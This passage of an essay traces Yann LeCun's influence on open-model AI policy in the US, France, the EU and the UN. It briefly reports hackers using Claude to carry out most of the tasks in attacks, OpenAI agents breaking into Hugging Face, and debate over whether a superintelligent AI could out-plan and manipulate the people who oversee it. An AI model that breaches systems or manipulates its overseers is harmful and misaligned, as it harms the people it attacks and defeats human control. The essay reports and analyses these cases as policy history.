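In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers backed by the Chinese state had used its model Claude to attack about 30 organizations, with the AI performing most of the tasks. Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, called for urgent regulation. LeCun replied in a post quoted by Fortune (2025), "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture." According to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*, he said companies were using questionable studies to frighten people into accepting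 rules that would shut out open models.

Security researchers had also complained that Anthropic gave too little technical detail for others to check its account. But the hackers had used a closed model, so the report was an odd basis for arguing against open ones. If anything, it gave both sides some support. Claude's safeguards had failed to stop the hackers, but Anthropic had been able to notice them and close their accounts because it ran the model itself. The Hugging Face hack eight months later made the general warning harder to dismiss.

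### The open-weights letter of 2026

On 24 July 2026, a group of companies led by Nvidia and Microsoft published a letter defending open weights. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* reports that the letter came four days after news that the administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote his first post on X about the letter (Fortune, 2026).

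The letter resembles LeCun's testimony. It begins with the history of open-source software, says that many independent testers make AI safer, and warns against leaving the technology to a few providers. It acknowledges the danger more openly than he did, stating that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. It argues that defenders therefore need models as capable as the attackers'.

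LeCun's name is not on the open letter in Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Only organizations signed it, and his company, AMI Labs, was not among the original 25. Willison counted 235 signatories on 2 August in *Open letters about AI development* (2026). The next day, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) put the total above 270, still without AMI Labs. Mistral, which like AMI Labs is based in Paris, did sign, so location doesn't explain AMI Labs's absence.

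Tom's Hardware observed that none of the first signatories sold access to a closed frontier model, so they all had little to lose by defending openness. OpenAI and Google soon signed too, so the companies of two of the three men LeCun had accused in 2023 now publicly opposed early restrictions on open models.

Anthropic did not join the letter, and replied that it had never sought a ban and wanted mandatory tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Fortune (2026) reports that Amodei also disputed the letter's claims about security. The same tests would affect open and closed models differently, however, because a company can correct a closed model after release, while the developer of an open one has to get it right beforehand. LeCun could fairly call that a heavier burden on open models. Anthropic could reply that the burden comes from open release itself and would exist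 under any honest test.

### Whether LeCun spoke for Meta

LeCun's critics had an obvious reason to doubt his independence while he worked at Meta. The Decoder suggested in 2023 that Meta might want its models to become a common foundation for other companies' products, as Google's Android is for phones, and then earn money from additional services. Rules that made open release risky would have spoiled such a plan.

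LeCun's testimony doesn't separate the two interests. He told the senators that he did not work on products or policies but did advise Meta on its AI strategy. When Ossoff asked for his view, LeCun said it was his own "and also Meta's policy".

The Decoder nevertheless thought him sincere, since a scientist of his rank could choose his employer, and he may have started Meta's open-source strategy himself. His later conduct supports this view. He kept defending open models after leaving Meta, even as the company turned to closed ones. In June 2026 he attacked American limits on foreign access to models from Anthropic, a company he despises. Meta's interest better explains why it was happy to send him to the Senate than why he holds his beliefs.

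### Lobbyists and China

Companies and investors did most of the organized work against restrictions. Ben Horowitz of a16z told Axios (2024) that parts of Biden's order were "stunningly obviously regulatory capture". Axios also reported that start-ups and academics were stepping up their presence in Washington. a16z set up a website that helped citizens write to legislators against SB 1047, and it sent Wiener a detailed rebuttal of the bill. In that letter, a16z (2024) argued that the bill would hold back investment and weaken the United States' lead in technology. LeCun strengthened this campaign because he could say that the danger itself was imaginary, a claim that carries more weight from a Turing Award winner than from an investor.

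Competition with China probably did more to change federal policy. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released an open-weight model close to the best American ones, and restricting American open models began to look like leaving open-weight development to a rival. Casado, Midha and Torenberg (2025), in *The State of American AI Policy*, count China's rapid progress among the causes of the federal government's turn toward open source. As a16z partners, they had good reason to credit their own lobbying instead, so their emphasis on China deserves some weight.

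Progress in Chinese open models undercut part of LeCun's case. He had told the Senate that open release would let America improve its models faster than its adversaries could build on them. That prediction had gone wrong, which was part of the reason his policy gained support. By July 2026 Chinese open models had become so good that Washington was considering a ban.

In justifying their decisions to leave open models alone, officials also did not use the argument that sets LeCun apart from other defenders of those models, that AI cannot escape human control. The NTIA kept the option of future restrictions, Newsom accepted the need to prevent a catastrophe, and the Action Plan called for testing the most advanced models for national-security risks.

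## Who took up his arguments in industry and government

In Washington LeCun testified and signed letters. In France he helped write the government's expert advice.

### The French AI commission

On 19 September 2023, the day LeCun testified to the US Senate, the French government set up a 15-member commission on AI that included him. The economist Philippe Aghion and the former telecoms executive Anne Bouverot chaired it. The other members included Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral; Cédric O, a co-founder of Mistral and former digital minister; and Luc Julia, a co-creator of Apple's assistant Siri.

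In its report, *AI: Our Ambition for France* (2024), the commission said people should not be afraid of AI but urged vigilance. It wrote that today's AI would not end humanity, and recalled the early fear that fast trains would blind their passengers. It called an existential threat from AI hypothetical and said this prospect should not dominate policy. But it also wanted France to be able to test the most advanced systems to anticipate new dangers. LeCun's reassurance is broader because it also covers future machines.

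The commission was careless in describing the warnings it rejected. It described the extinction statement of May 2023 but cited the pause letter of March in its footnote, and it counted 60 signatories when there were hundreds.

The commission concluded that open models posed no significant additional risk compared with closed ones. It cited a RAND study as evidence that a model is no more help than a search engine in making a biological weapon. It conceded that open models cut the cost of producing disinformation by 70% and make it easier to create sexual images of people without their consent, but argued that restrictions would not help because models that could do these things were already widely available. That reasoning works for abilities the public already has, but Bengio worries about new abilities in future models, which it doesn't cover.

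Several of the commission's views resemble LeCun's. It expected machines to surpass people gradually, thought robots would lag behind, and counted the concentration of AI in a few hands among the main dangers. But it also predicted that progress would probably come from combining machine learning with older, rule-based methods, an approach LeCun has long argued against. Its proposal for a World AI Organization that would set binding standards for AI systems also differs from his views.

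LeCun certainly had a direct role, but it is unclear how much he influenced the result. The members gave the text their "general approval" as a majority consensus after 23 plenary sessions. Mensch and O also had a commercial reason to defend open models, since Mistral published them.

### France and the EU AI Act

While the commission was working, France took LeCun's side on a central question in the European Union's AI Act, whether to regulate AI models themselves or only their uses. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy refused tighter rules for foundation models, the large models on which companies build other products. The European Parliament and Spain, which held the EU presidency, had wanted red-teaming before release and outside audits afterwards (Verfassungsblog, 2023). The three governments preferred to let developers regulate themselves and to apply strict rules to risky applications.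 Meyer (2023) writes in *Europe’s quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* that under their plan the law would have covered ChatGPT but not GPT-4, the model behind it.

Mistral is more likely to have influenced the governments. Verfassungsblog writes that they acted under pressure from Mistral and the German company Aleph Alpha, and TIME reports that both companies had argued against regulating foundation models. Cédric O, a close ally of President Macron, led Mistral's lobbying. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French think-tank IFRI told RFI that France "wanted to protect this French nugget". Meyer discusses the governments' motives without mentioning LeCun, and the commission did not report until four months after the talks stalled.

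Shortly before the deadlock, O, Bouverot and the French digital minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, all signed Mozilla's statement on openness alongside LeCun, which is some evidence of contact between them. The signatures show that they agreed with him, but not who had persuaded whom.

O later gave his account under oath to a parliamentary inquiry, recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Audition, ouverte à la presse, de M. Cédric O* (2026). He said he had broadly approved of the Act's original design, but that after the pause letter, which he called Elon Musk's, the European Commission began to regulate models according to their power, regardless of what people used them for. He explained his objection with an example borrowed from Julia, that no law regulates hammers but the law forbids hitting someone with one. Cyrielle Chatelain, who was questioning him, replied that a hammer does not decide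 where it strikes.

LeCun shares O's objection, but O credited it to Julia. O mentioned LeCun only as an entrepreneur who had raised about €1 billion on "a simple idea" and would probably fail. O also said that aircraft would never have existed if regulators had set the rules before inventors built planes and died in them. This resembles LeCun's comparison with jets, except that O mentions the deaths.

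France failed to weaken the Act, according to GZERO Media. The final law regulates general-purpose models and sets extra requirements for those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Meta's largest open model of 2024 was trained with almost four times that many.

### The United Nations and Project Tapestry

In June 2026 LeCun gave a keynote at the UN's Open Source Week (transcript in Belshaw, 2026, *On the importance of Open Source AI*). He said he had made much the same case to the Security Council 18 months earlier and that it "didn't go very far".

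LeCun argued that AI assistants will soon supply most of what people read and learn. If those assistants belong to a handful of companies in the United States and China, he said, other countries will lose control over their languages, cultures and politics. In 2023 he had told the Senate that the open industry standard should be American, but at the UN he offered countries a way to avoid depending on either the United States or China.

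His proposal is Project Tapestry, which he started with colleagues at the AI Alliance, a nonprofit that promotes open-source AI. Each participant would use its own computers to train a shared model on its own archives, then send the others only the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Combining the parameters, for example by averaging them, would produce a model that has learned from all the archives without anyone handing over the documents. Each country could then adapt the model to its own needs.

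LeCun had a direct role in the project, which grew out of a plan he said he had been promoting for almost three years. It is less clear how far others have taken up the plan. He reported that a first workshop, held in Paris in May, drew participants from several European countries, India, Japan, Korea, Vietnam and elsewhere, as well as from IBM, Nvidia, AMD and Intel. But attending a workshop doesn't commit anyone to supplying computers, and the chip makers would profit from any large new training effort. LeCun said that getting everyone to work together was a problem and that the project needed political support.

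Tapestry's plan for countries to build a language model together also fits awkwardly with LeCun's view that such models are a dead end. He responds that these models are good at storing knowledge, and that the next kind of AI offers a separate opportunity for cooperation.

In the same speech, he compared limiting access to AI for security reasons to limiting the printing press in the 15th century. The comparison works better for a model that answers questions than for agents that act, such as the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face a month later.

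### Executives and investors

Some executives who share LeCun's views held them before he could have influenced them. In 2015, for example, Andrew Ng likened worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He has since campaigned with LeCun, including against SB 1047.

Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told a House committee in June 2023 that open-source AI was "extremely aligned" with American values and interests, three months before LeCun made a similar case to the Senate. VentureBeat's account of Delangue's testimony does not mention LeCun, and Delangue put more stress than LeCun did on precautions, such as restricting access to some material and releasing models in stages. LeCun may have helped him indirectly, since Delangue's examples of what openness had achieved included PyTorch, a programming tool that came out of LeCun's laboratory at Facebook.

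Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of a16z, came closer to LeCun's reasoning in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He argued that AI has no urge to fight for survival because it did not evolve as animals did, which is also the core argument of LeCun and Zador's 2019 article. But Andreessen does not credit LeCun, and the psychologist Steven Pinker had made a similar point in 2015, so the essay is a parallel to LeCun's argument, though an unusually close one.

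*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reports that Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said AI's existing problems deserved full attention and doubted the more futuristic predictions. Clegg and LeCun were colleagues, so they could have discussed the subject privately without leaving a public trace.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* in July 2024. He argued that if everyone has similar models, institutions with more computing power can keep bad actors in check. LeCun, who advised Meta on its AI strategy, had made this argument the year before. Zuckerberg does not credit him in the essay, and he gives business reasons that would have been enough on their own to justify open release. Meta did not make its money by selling access to models, and Zuckerberg didn't want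 to depend on a competitor's technology the way Meta depends on Apple's phones.

Jensen Huang of Nvidia wrote in July 2026 that open models strengthen security and "enable sovereignty", a month after LeCun had made sovereignty the theme of his UN speech. But *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post* (Lichtenberg, 2026) does not mention LeCun, and shows how common such language had become. A week before Huang's post, President Xi Jinping had also presented China as the champion of openness in AI. Unlike LeCun, Huang said the world needs frontier closed models too. He also has a commercial interest, because every additional company that trains or runs a model may need Nvidia's chips.

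### Casado's statement to the Senate

Casado, the a16z partner who opposed Biden's order, sent a written statement, *The Greatest Technological Risks in the AI Era* (Casado, 2023), to a Senate forum on AI risk on 6 December 2023. It makes so many of LeCun's points that Casado may have taken them from LeCun.

Casado complained that people who predict the end of humanity offer little or no data. He said open code is safer because many people can search it for flaws, and that academics need open models for their research. He warned that heavy regulation would let a few large companies control AI and use it to manipulate society. He repeated, under the heading "regulatory capture", the charge LeCun had made on X five weeks earlier, but did not name LeCun.

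Casado argues that the other side hasn't proved its case and that regulation would help China. He reaches conclusions similar to LeCun's, but uses none of LeCun's arguments about how AI works.

Casado wrote in the statement that the AI industry had "now solved" the problem of explaining how models reach their conclusions. The same false claim had appeared a month earlier in a16z's letter to Biden. Two writers are unlikely to make such an unusual mistake independently, so the passage probably came from a16z's own material. LeCun had signed the letter, so in this instance he was endorsing the firm's argument. Casado could also have made the charge of regulatory capture without him. The idea is decades old in economics, and Andreessen had warned in June of a cartel of AI companies under government protection.

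### Arguments already in circulation

Casado also claimed that talk of doomsday distracts from present problems. Swoboda and colleagues call this the Distraction Argument and examine it as one of the three objections to existential risk that they consider most popular. They chose the three by their own judgment rather than by a count. Uuk, a coauthor, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter.

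The philosophers found the Distraction Argument largely unsupported. The success of ChatGPT explains the surge in AI investment better than fear of extinction does, and politicians kept working on present harms. Newsom, for example, signed bills on deepfakes around the time he vetoed SB 1047. The philosophers accept that some trade-offs exist, but they do not think attention to one danger generally reduces attention to another.

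Under the Argument from Human Frailty, AI becomes dangerous only through human carelessness or malice, so society should correct those faults and needn't spend much on studying an AI takeover. LeCun's complaint that OpenAI's sandboxes were badly designed rests on a similar idea. Swoboda and colleagues agree that reducing human error would prevent many disasters. But if every mistake in building AI counts as human frailty, the advice to correct human faults is empty, because someone still has to study the worst scenarios to learn which mistakes would be fatal.

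According to the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument, people will have many chances to stop a dangerous AI by declining to build it, keeping it away from weapons or switching it off. LeCun made a version of this argument to The Hub. Swoboda and colleagues agree that people can act before a superintelligent machine exists, but they doubt that later checkpoints would work, because such a machine could out-plan and manipulate the people in charge. They add that the pause letter, which LeCun opposed, can itself be seen as an attempt to use a checkpoint.

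Others had made these arguments independently of LeCun. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, said people would notice a hostile AI and turn off the computers. Pinker's advice about a doomsday computer was "don't build one". An executive or senator who repeats such points could have heard them from many people other than LeCun. These points do not include the argument most closely associated with him, that machines would have no drive to dominate.

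### The Trump administration

David Sacks, an AI adviser to President Trump, said in September 2026 that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" and that developers were responsible for making their technology safe, according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026). A year earlier, he had accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture through fear-mongering. LeCun agrees with all of this. But someone can call the alarm a panic without accepting LeCun's technical reasons, for instance because they worry that regulation would slow American companies.

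Bessent's remark about the Hugging Face breach shows even less. It is about who was at fault in one incident and implies nothing about whether people can control more capable systems, so a person who expects AI to kill everyone could also blame OpenAI's management.

Support for open models also reached the White House more directly through Sriram Krishnan, an AI adviser there who favors them and had been a partner at a16z.

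LeCun has criticized the Trump administration. In 2025 he accused the United States of destroying its system of public research funding, and in June 2026 he attacked its limits on foreign access to Anthropic's models. He and the administration also want open models for different purposes. The AI Action Plan treats them as a way to spread American technology and values, whereas LeCun promotes Tapestry so that other countries can build AI around their own values.

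### Meta's change of course

LeCun had more access to Meta's leaders than to any government, but he failed to keep their support. He told the UN audience he had tried to interest Meta's leaders in his plan for a global open model, but it "didn't quite fly". In the summer of 2025 Zuckerberg hired Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, to lead a new effort to build superintelligence. In July Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly. In November LeCun announced he was leaving, and Meta went on to develop closed models.

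Zuckerberg's earlier case for openness had rested largely on business reasons, which can change whatever LeCun thinks, so Meta's change of policy doesn't necessarily show that LeCun once had influence there and lost it. Zuckerberg also justified the new caution with a safety argument of the kind LeCun had spent years opposing. Meta hasn't abandoned openness altogether, since Lichtenberg lists it among the signatories of the July 2026 letter defending open weights.

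The heads of rival laboratories have not accepted LeCun's view either. In 2026, Altman and Amodei signed a letter warning that AI could erode the "knowledge barriers" that have kept biological weapons out of the wrong hands, as Gizmodo reported. LeCun told the UN that people widely overstate this danger.

On 28 July 2026, Amodei and other employees of AI companies signed another letter, this one calling for tools to slow automated AI development, where AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories, including Meta employees.
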